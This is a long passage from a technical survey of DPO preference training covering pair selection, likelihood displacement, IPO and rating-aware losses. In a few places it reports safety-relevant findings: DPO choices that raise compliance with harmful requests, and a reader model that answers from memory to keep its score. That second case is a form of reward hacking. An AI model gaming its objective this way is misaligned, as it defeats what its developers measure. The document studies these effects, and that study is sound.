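Most of the evidence favours pairs with a clear difference in score. Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that using a higher-scoring losing response, one standard deviation above the mean, cut the win rate from 48.2% to 34.6%. Lee and colleagues found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in quality could match or beat the full set of 16,500. Selecting pairs by how well each reasoning step followed from the last worked most consistently.

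Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied a public dataset of 61,000 pairs rated by language models. In about half the pairs, the ratings differed by less than 1 point. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three rating-gap bands, and the results got worse as the gap shrank. However, the model improved when they used DPO on the other pairs and then SFT on the winners of the small-gap pairs. This is probably because a winner can be worth copying even if it is hardly better than the loser.

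Two other methods from 2026 deliberately keep small gaps. In their second stage, Mohsin and colleagues compared solutions that used the same strategy, to teach finer distinctions. A quarter of these pairs had a gap below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 45% had gaps of at least 0.30, so the experiment doesn't show that small gaps would work alone.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, even discard the half of their pairs with the largest gap, but their gap reflects how far apart the two answers are rather than how much better one is. One model writes a question and a hint, and the generator answers the question with and without the hint. The answer with the hint is the winner. The gap is how much the log-probability of the unassisted answer drops, averaged over its tokens, when the generator sees the hint. Huang and colleagues argue that pairs whose answers are very far apart teach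 superficial differences and pull the generator too far from the reference model.

These findings are compatible if the best pairs have similar texts and clearly different results. If two versions of the bridge query differed only in "rebuilt" and "replacement" but ranked the passage 14th and 2nd, the generator could learn which word made the difference. However, DPO on nearly identical texts can make both of them less likely. None of these experiments varied the difference in wording and the difference in score separately.

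Near-duplicate samples can also dominate the pairs without adding information, for example when four of six queries differ only in punctuation. Comparing the retrieved documents reveals duplicates that differ in wording. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) found that when two queries retrieved exactly the same documents, the final results differed only 4.1% of the time.

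### When all the samples tie or the result is noisy

An input gives no pair if every sample passes or every sample fails. If each sample has a probability $p$ of passing, the chance that $n$ independent samples include both outcomes is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A preference pair needs one text that passes and one that fails. If half of the generator's texts for an input pass, four samples have an 88% chance of including both. If only one in twenty passes, the chance is 19% with four samples and 56% with sixteen. With a fixed number of samples, the training set is therefore weighted towards inputs of medium difficulty and leaves out many of those where the generator most needs to improve.

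Developers can draw more samples for hard inputs. Mohsin and colleagues also had the model repair its low-scoring solutions, and kept a repair only if it raised the judge's score. When every sample is good, developers can take rejected responses from elsewhere. *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains a model to give feedback on students' wrong answers, uses feedback written for a different wrong answer. This feedback is useful as a rejected response because it is fluent and on topic but usually doesn't fit the student's answer well.

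The downstream result may also depend on chance. Suppose a reader model answers correctly 55% of the time with one query and 45% of the time with another. After one run each, the scores tie in about half of cases, and the worse query scores higher in 40% of the rest. Ranking the two correctly 95% of the time takes roughly 135 runs per query. Halving the difference in accuracy quadruples that number.

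Surio and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by using the same random numbers for both queries. A language model picks each token using its probabilities and some random numbers. If the search and the grading involve no randomness, a developer can replace the query and replay the rest of the process with the same random numbers. When the change of query hardly matters, both runs then tend to end the same way, producing a tie instead of a random win. This cut the share of decisions that received credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. With this method, halving a small difference between the queries only doubles the number of runs needed, provided that the worse query rarely wins.

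They used these scores for reinforcement learning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 42.7%, compared with 40.3% for a similar method that used independent runs and generated the same number of tokens. The technique should work just as well for labelling DPO pairs.

### What if different models write the winners and losers?

Some developers skip the downstream run and use a larger model's text as the winner in every pair and a smaller model's text as the loser. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two texts can improve a generator even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this with a simple score, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

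| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings beat 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings beat 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between them, far past either one. This supports the hypothesis but also shows that DPO can overshoot badly.

In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the Tülu 3 developers had used much stronger models to write the responses and spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o judgements to rank them. Lee and colleagues found that the approach also works for reasoning. Using stronger models to write the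 preferred responses had little effect on results in mathematics but steadily improved those in science and programming.

However, the preferred response has to be meaningfully better than the rejected one. *Olmo 3* reports no gain from upgrading the models that wrote the responses, probably because the rejected responses had become nearly as good as the preferred ones. Its best results came from combining pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge, since the two kinds improved different skills.

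The winner can't be too weak either. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, improved DPO in small models by dropping every pair whose winner scored lower than a new text from the model being trained. Their rule is stricter than Geng and colleagues' rule that the winner must not be much worse than what the generator already writes.

A more serious problem is that models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its texts and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who always bets on the text with bullet points, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them, will pick the winner 80% of the time. Curci and colleagues show that, in general, the accuracy of such a bet is

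$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the rates at which the two models use the feature. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. DPO minimises a classifier's loss, and it can do so by learning bullet points.

To test how strong such cues are, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold type and hash signs, but not on answer length. It scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

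Training on data from a single pair of models also gave poor results. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from a dataset built with many generators and a judge, but lost 0.1 points from single-pair data. The team then sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and built pairs in which the preferred response always came from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table gives the average gain in points for four trained models.

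| Trained model | Single pair of generators | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

All of these gains were much smaller than those from the judged data. They are also only indirect evidence that style was the problem, because the team didn't alter the texts' style directly, and changing the generators may have affected the texts' quality too.

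In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training on pairs pooled from several model families gave worse results than training on pairs from the best single family. They did better by training a separate set of small weight changes on each family's pairs and then merging the sets. In the pooled data, the larger model of each family still wrote the preferred text in every pair, so any shortcut within a family remained.

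The choice of pairs can make a model less safe with little effect on its general test scores. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o's responses as winners and the trained model's own responses as losers. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. The resulting models scored about the same on general knowledge and reasoning as models trained on other data, but they complied with harmful requests more often than models trained only on their own responses, which a reward model had ranked to form the pairs.

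The recipe at the start of this section avoids the problem of different authors, because the generator writes both the winner and the loser. Style can still predict the label if it correlates with success, for instance if longer queries tend to retrieve better results. A quick check before training is to see whether a classifier can pick the winners from length and formatting alone.

### Which step deserves the credit?

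A query is often one step in a longer process, where a search engine uses it to find passages and a reader model then writes an answer. If the answer is wrong, the query may still have been good. To judge the query, a developer has to keep everything before it the same, replace only the query, and rerun the later steps with the same models and settings. The outputs of those steps must be allowed to change, because the query affects the answer through them.

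In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this procedure for teams of language models that work in sequence. It requires a record of everything that later steps depend on, including search results and stored memory. With a team of two models, they ran each alternative message four times and compared the resulting rankings with reference rankings based on 16 runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such reference rankings. A model trained to predict the value of each message reached only 0.29. The noise in each step's estimate depends on the number of runs at that step and not on the length of the chain, but a fixed budget allows fewer runs per step in a longer chain.

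Another approach is to remove a team member and measure how the result changes, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. This measures the value of having that member, not the value of one message over another. Chen and colleagues prove that this method shifts the credit of all alternatives at the same step by the same amount. The shift cancels out in a DPO pair because both texts belong to the same step, but it distorts comparisons between steps.

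Changing one text at a time can also miss what several texts achieve together. *Relevance to Utility* (2025) trains a model to rewrite retrieved documents so that another model can answer questions from them. A rewritten document may contain only part of the answer, so it may fail on its own but succeed in combination with others. The method therefore builds preference pairs from whole sets of documents.

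A step can be rewarded for doing the wrong job even when credit is assigned correctly. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes a system in which the reader model should answer from retrieved passages. After training on the final result alone, the reader answers from memory instead, so the score doesn't drop even though the search no longer matters. A query generator could similarly write its own guess at the answer into the query for the reader to copy. The developer can prevent this by giving the reader only the user's original question and the retrieved passages.

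## What can go wrong in the loss even when the evaluator is right?

DPO can fail even when the evaluator picks the better text as the winner in every pair. The winner can become less likely during training, beta can stop restraining the generator, and a narrow win can count as much as a clear one.

### Why the winner can become less likely

In the worked pair, training moved the winner's log-probability from −42 to −38 and the loser's from −40 to −46. If training had instead moved them to −47 and −55, the margin would still be 1.0 and the loss 0.313, but the winner would be about 150 times less likely than at the start.

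This may seem impossible, since the gradient pushes the winner up and the loser down. But both texts depend on the same parameters, so a push on one also moves the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{winner: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \qquad\qquad \text{loser: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

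The winner's change in log-probability minus the loser's is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is positive whenever the two gradients differ, so the margin grows. But the winner's log-probability falls whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, with two parameters and gradients $g_w = (1, 1)$ and $g_l = (3, 0)$, the winner's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the loser's by 6.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the winner's probability *likelihood displacement* and show that it happens even with a single training prompt and one-token answers. They used DPO to train three open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. With "No" as the winner and "Never" as the loser, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes"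 was among the tokens that gained most. With "Sure" as the winner and "Yes" as the loser, Llama-3-8B's probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

The lost probability sometimes moves to harmless texts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

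### Where the lost probability goes

The final layer of a language model holds a vector for each token. The rest of the network turns the text so far into another vector, called the hidden embedding. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and a higher score makes the token more probable. When the winning and losing outputs are each a single token, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's.

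In an invented example, the first number in each token's vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), which points away from emphasis but also towards agreement. The table shows the effect of one large step that leaves the token vectors unchanged.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (winner) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
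| Never (loser) | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has risen far more than that of either. The headings experiment by Geng and colleagues showed a similar overshoot, in which a model trained to prefer three headings over two produced 81 headings.

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

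$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the winner, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the loser. The score has the same form as the winner's change above, but with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the winner will become less likely.

The team tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The winners' log-probabilities fell further in sets with higher scores, and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one text in a pair into the other did not predict the effect, so how similar two texts look is not a reliable sign of whether the pair is risky.

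Length also affects the score. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product, so a long loser adds many positive terms. Pairs with high scores often have a loser that is longer than the winner. A short correct solution paired with a long, rambling failure could score high for this reason.

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Each model wrote two responses to every request. The researchers labelled refusals as preferred over responses that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses had been refusals, so training lowered the probability of one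 refusal in favour of another and made compliance more likely.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Training with DPO on a separate set of responses, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals, also did not cause displacement.

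A developer who builds pairs from downstream results would normally discard ties, which would have removed most of the pairs that caused the harm here. Outcome-derived pairs are therefore somewhat safer, but two queries can get clearly different results and still have similar hidden embeddings.

DPO can shift probability to texts that don't appear in the training data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO with a small beta wrongly infers high rewards for such texts, so both the winners and the losers in the dataset become less likely.

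### Adding a term for the winner's likelihood

A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the winner to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this combination to train a model on mathematics:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the winner, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. If the winner in the worked pair has 20 tokens and $\alpha$ is 1, the total loss is 2.21 when the winner's log-probability is −38 and 2.66 when it is −47. The loss is now lower for the outcome in which the winner became more likely.

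The method, Iterative RPO for short, runs in rounds. The team started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a large open model of the time, and about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. Solutions with the correct final answer could be used as winners in the training pairs, and the rest as losers. The team added human-written solutions to the winners so that every problem had at least one. They formed ten pairs per problem and filtered some out, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The model trained on these pairs then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as the reference model for that round.

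| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the winners | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the winners, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on the same winners, but adding the likelihood term raised accuracy by more than 11 points. Plots of log-probabilities suggest why. Under plain DPO, the winners became less likely as training went on, especially if the model had already been fine-tuned on them with SFT, whereas the added term made them more likely. SFT alone had a different weakness, since it raised the losers' log-probabilities almost as much as the winners'.

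Two rounds reached 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, so the gain from later rounds didn't come only from having more data. Iterative RPO also raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a set of harder problems, and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, added the same kind of term and got worse results. Their model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, could write Python code, run it and continue reasoning from the output. It had already gone through three passes of SFT on 510,000 solutions. The term helped when they repeated the test with a model that had received only 100 steps of SFT.

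| Starting model | Test | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | After DPO with the likelihood term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFT, three rounds of DPO | GSM8K | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 46.1 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of SFT, one round of DPO | GSM8K | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| | MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the imitation term helps a model that has not yet learned to write good solutions. A model that has learned this gains little from more imitation, and the term makes its outputs less varied. Less variety is a handicap when later rounds depend on the model's own samples, and with the term, their best model came from the second round, not the third. The model trained without the term was more accurate, even though it gave its training winners a lower average log-probability partway through the third round (−166, compared with −126 with the term).

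This explanation fits their own experiments but doesn't fully account for the results of Pang and colleagues, who also tried the term on a model already trained with SFT on the winners. That model reached the same 73.1%, compared with 60.3% for plain DPO. Perhaps it still had a lot to learn from imitation, since it solved only 65.2% of the problems before DPO.

The learning rate may also be part of the answer. At a rate of one millionth, Xiong and colleagues saw their model's reasoning collapse within a few steps of plain DPO. At 0.4 millionths or less, with solutions sampled from the model itself, training went well. Pang and colleagues used 0.7 millionths on a model ten times larger, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a lower rate might have narrowed the gap for plain DPO.

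Xiong and colleagues trace the collapse to the loser's gradient. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so it can become very large as the loser's probability approaches zero. Training then mostly lowers the loser's probability, and the winner's probability can't recover. If the model wrote both texts, both start with reasonable probabilities, and a small learning rate helps keep them there.

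The likelihood (SFT) term also prevented the fall in refusals in experiments by Razin and colleagues, but removing the risky pairs raised refusal rates further. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs a case in which DPO fails even with this term. The term is therefore worth testing, particularly on a model that is new to the task, but the pairs still need to be chosen well.

Lu and Liu (2024), in *Mining the Explainability and Generalization*, instead used explicit constraints to train a model that checks facts and explains its verdicts. Each winner had to become more likely than under the reference model by a set factor, and each loser less likely. Training also adjusted each constraint's weight in the loss.

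### What to monitor during training

The loss and the margin can't reveal displacement, because both improve while it happens. The winners' log-probabilities can be tracked instead, but higher values are not always better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. Raising the winners' likelihood or widening the gap between winners and losers did not reliably improve the answers. A high likelihood for the winners went with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output and better answers to new prompts.

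Shi and colleagues propose two signs that this variety has gone too far. Both are based on the ten tokens that the model considers most likely at each position:

- **The entropy of these ten tokens starts to fall.** Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the probability of the winner's token falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, then drops back to 0.47. The rise means that alternatives are catching up with the winner's token, and the drop means that one of them has replaced it.
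- **The total probability of these ten tokens shrinks.** The model is then more likely to pick an improbable token, and it may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

A more recent experiment supports a simpler check. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer service tasks with software tools. The 161 preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. Each pair contrasted the action in a successful attempt with the action in a failed attempt at the same task, at the point where the two diverged. Tang tried 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of steps, and describes three of them in detail:

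| Beta | Learning rate (millionths) | Steps | Winner's implicit reward | Margin | Pairs in the right order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 0.20 | 5 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Collapse on banking tasks |
| 0.15 | 8 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Collapse on airline and retail tasks |

The model that failed on airline and retail tasks had the largest margin and ordered the most pairs correctly. The negative implicit reward for its winners shows that they had become less likely than under the reference model. Tang's formula for this reward omits beta, which doesn't affect the sign. Across all 16 runs, Tang found that a positive implicit reward for the winner was the most useful sign of a healthy model.

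The best model raised the average task score only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355, and the training pairs came from the same tasks that Tang used for testing. The failed runs also trained for longer, one of them at a higher learning rate, so the negative reward may be a symptom of excessive training rather than the cause of the collapse. It could still serve as a warning. Together with the findings of Shi and colleagues, this suggests that a small drop in the winners' likelihood may be harmless, but a large one is a reason to test an earlier checkpoint on the actual task.

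### Why beta loses its hold when labels never vary

The Bradley–Terry model gives the weaker text some chance of winning, but a program that ranks search results picks the same winner every time. The model can give that winner a probability of 1 only if the difference between the two rewards is infinite.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that with an infinite difference in reward, the best generator never writes the loser, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. The generator's probability for each text contains the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and an infinite difference in reward divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite.

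If the winner of a single pair wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons, the average DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the margin equals $\log(p/(1-p))$. Dividing this by beta gives the change needed in the gap between the two log-probabilities.

| Winner wins | Best margin | Change in the gap, beta 0.1 | Change in the gap, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
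| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Beta limits how far the model moves from the reference model as long as the output that usually loses a comparison sometimes wins it. If the same output always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities widens, and beta affects only how quickly the updates shrink.

A correct label can therefore have too strong an effect. In the bridge example, a query that puts the passage at rank 2 is always better than one that puts it at rank 3, but the reward is only 0.17 higher. With beta at 0.5, the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty raises the better query's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 1.4. DPO on the pair keeps pushing the worse query's probability towards zero, even though that query is also good.

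Human labels can cause the same problem when there are few of them. A text that would win 80% of comparisons against another wins three in a row about half the time, and most datasets contain only one comparison per pair. In practice, the gap doesn't become infinite, because different pairs partly contradict one another and developers stop training early. A program's labels are more consistent, so contradictions limit the gap less.

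Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because its separate reward model never fits the labels perfectly. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" shows that DPO in effect maximises $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that a text beats another text drawn from a fixed distribution. This reward is unbounded, and raising a text's win rate from 99% to 99.9% increases it as much as raising the win rate from 50% to 91%. The paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces this reward with $p$ itself, which can't exceed 1.

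For a preference pair, let $\Delta$ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, which is the DPO margin before multiplication by beta. In the notation of Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is zero when $\Delta$ reaches a target of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. With beta at 0.1, the target is 5. In the worked pair, log-probabilities of −40 for the winner and −43 for the loser meet it exactly. At −38 and −46, $\Delta$ is 10, so IPO would narrow the gap, while DPO would keep widening it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also states that the squared loss keeps the log-ratios of pairs near those of the reference model, and that minimising the DPO loss does not.

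However, IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Log-probabilities of −47 and −50 also give a $\Delta$ of 5 and a loss of zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, not the probability of either text. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

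Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best solution, but only if the comparisons cover every text the reference model could generate, which no real dataset does. They compared IPO with DPO on simple illustrative problems, not on language models. In later experiments by Shi and colleagues, the answers of IPO-trained models also got worse after about 1,000 training steps.

### Using the size of the score gap

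IPO sets the same target for every pair, so, like DPO, it ignores how much better one text did than the other. The evaluator has already measured the difference, and a loss can use it. The developers of Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B did this with reward-aware preference optimisation. (It is also abbreviated to RPO, but is unrelated to Iterative RPO.) If $m$ is the DPO margin and $s$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

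$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(m) \log \frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(s)} + \big(1-\sigma(m)\big) \log \frac{1-\sigma(m)}{1-\sigma(s)}$$

This is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one with the generator's implied probability that the winner wins and the other with the probability implied by the scores. It is zero when $m$ equals $s$. The probability implied by the scores is a soft label, which replaces the hard label that the winner always wins.

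In the bridge example, the queries ranked 2 and 14 have reciprocal ranks that differ by 0.43, which gives a soft label of 61%. For ranks 2 and 3, the difference is 0.17 and the label is 54%. With beta at 0.1, the gap in log-probability should widen by 4.3 for the first pair and by 1.7 for the second. These changes give the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, so beta works as intended again.

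The soft label depends on the units of the score. If the developer reported reciprocal rank in percentage points, the first difference would be 43 instead of 0.43, and the soft label would be almost 100%. With a pass-or-fail check, every difference is 1, so the soft label is always 73%. This gives the margin a finite target but doesn't distinguish narrow wins from clear ones. Running the task several times with each text and using the pass rates as scores would distinguish them.

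Viano and colleagues propose three other losses that use ratings. Rating DPO (RDPO) subtracts a multiple of the score difference from the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, s\right)$$

The developer sets $\beta_1$ according to how far they trust the scores, and a smaller value gives the scores more influence. With $\beta/\beta_1$ at 1, a pair with a margin of 1.0 has a weight of 0.27 if the scores are equal, as in ordinary DPO, but 0.73 if they differ by 2. Pairs with a clear winner therefore keep a strong influence on training for longer. The loss still has no finite minimum for a single pair, so it doesn't solve the problem of labels that never vary. Rating IPO (RIPO) applies IPO's squared loss to the same adjusted margin, which gives each pair a finite target.

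The third loss, ML-RDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a squared penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(s - m)^2}{2V}$$

Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the errors in the score differences. The penalty pulls the margin towards $s$ and stops it from growing without limit. The developer can also use pairs without scores, to which only the first term applies.

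Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. This amount grows exponentially with the range of the rewards for known methods that use only the winner's identity, but only polynomially for ML-RDPO. The Bradley–Terry model gives an intuition for the difference. If two rewards differ by 10, the weaker text wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so telling a difference of 10 from one of 12 takes a huge number of comparisons, whereas accurate ratings show the difference directly.

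In the main experiments, the team trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and its ratings. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on two sets of prompts, which gave six comparisons of the training methods. RDPO came first in three, ML-RDPO in two and Nvidia's loss in one. DPO and IPO, which don't use the ratings, never came first.

The team also tested RDPO with faulty ratings by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. The results quickly got worse with $\beta_1$ at 1/40, which places great trust in the scores, but hardly changed with $\beta_1$ at 1/10. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when half the pairs had no ratings.

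These results are promising for outcome-derived pairs, but language models produced both the ratings and the final verdicts. The experiments don't show how well the methods work with search ranks or pass rates. The team also tuned the new settings of its own methods on one of the three models, which may have given those methods a small advantage.

The score difference also doesn't show whether both texts are good or both are bad. Viano and colleagues observe that a generator should imitate both texts if they are good and avoid both if they are bad. A search engine gives each query its own rank, which would distinguish these cases, but none of their three losses uses the individual scores.

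## Does DPO beat supervised fine-tuning, and does it need fresh samples?

After a developer samples and scores several texts, the simplest way to use the scores is to fine-tune on the best texts and discard the rest. DPO also trains on lower-scoring texts, which makes training harder to get right, so it should give better results than this baseline to justify the added difficulty.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls the baseline rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each question, and SFT trains it on the correct ones. In a fair comparison, SFT and DPO start from the same model and use the same sampled texts and scores, but SFT trains on the winners alone and DPO trains on pairs of winners and losers. In the bridge example, SFT would train on the two keyword rewrites at rank 2, while DPO would also learn from the rewrites that did worse.

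Many published comparisons don't meet this standard. Some compare DPO on sampled texts with SFT on human-written ones, so both the method and the data differ. Others run DPO after SFT and attribute the whole gain to DPO, although more SFT might have helped too. In the Iterative RPO experiments, which used the same winners for both methods, plain DPO did worse than SFT, but DPO with a likelihood term did better than SFT.

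### What the loser adds

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes SFT as teaching a model "what to do", whereas many preference methods also teach it "what not to do". SFT on good texts can even make bad ones more likely. An SFT step moves the parameters along $g_w$, the gradient of the good text's log-probability, so the bad text's log-probability changes in proportion to $g_w \cdot g_l$, where $g_l$ is the bad text's gradient. This product is often positive when the same model wrote both texts for the same input, because the texts are similar.

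With the gradients from the earlier example, $g_w = (1, 1)$ and $g_l = (3, 0)$, a step of SFT on the winner raises the winner's log-probability by 2 units and the loser's by 3, whereas the DPO step lowered both but lowered the loser's more. The effect of SFT was milder in the Iterative RPO experiments, where the losers' log-probabilities rose almost as much as the winners'.

SFT does have a more clearly defined optimum than DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses and one preference pair, in which the first response beats the second. The SFT loss reaches its minimum only when the first response has a probability of 1. The DPO loss can also reach zero when the probabilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which leaves most of the probability on the third response, which is not in the pair.

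Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive where each method would end up with unlimited data and an ideal model. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of winners in the dataset and $\pi_l$ the distribution of losers. SFT ends at $\pi_w$ itself. DPO ends at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

if the winner and loser of each pair are independent draws from the two distributions. A text that is equally common among winners and losers gets no push in either direction. Suppose a text makes up 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers. SFT gives it a probability of 20%. DPO with beta at 1 multiplies its probability under the reference model by 2, and with beta at 0.1 by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. When beta is 1 and the losers are ordinary samples from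 the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the two methods have the same optimum.

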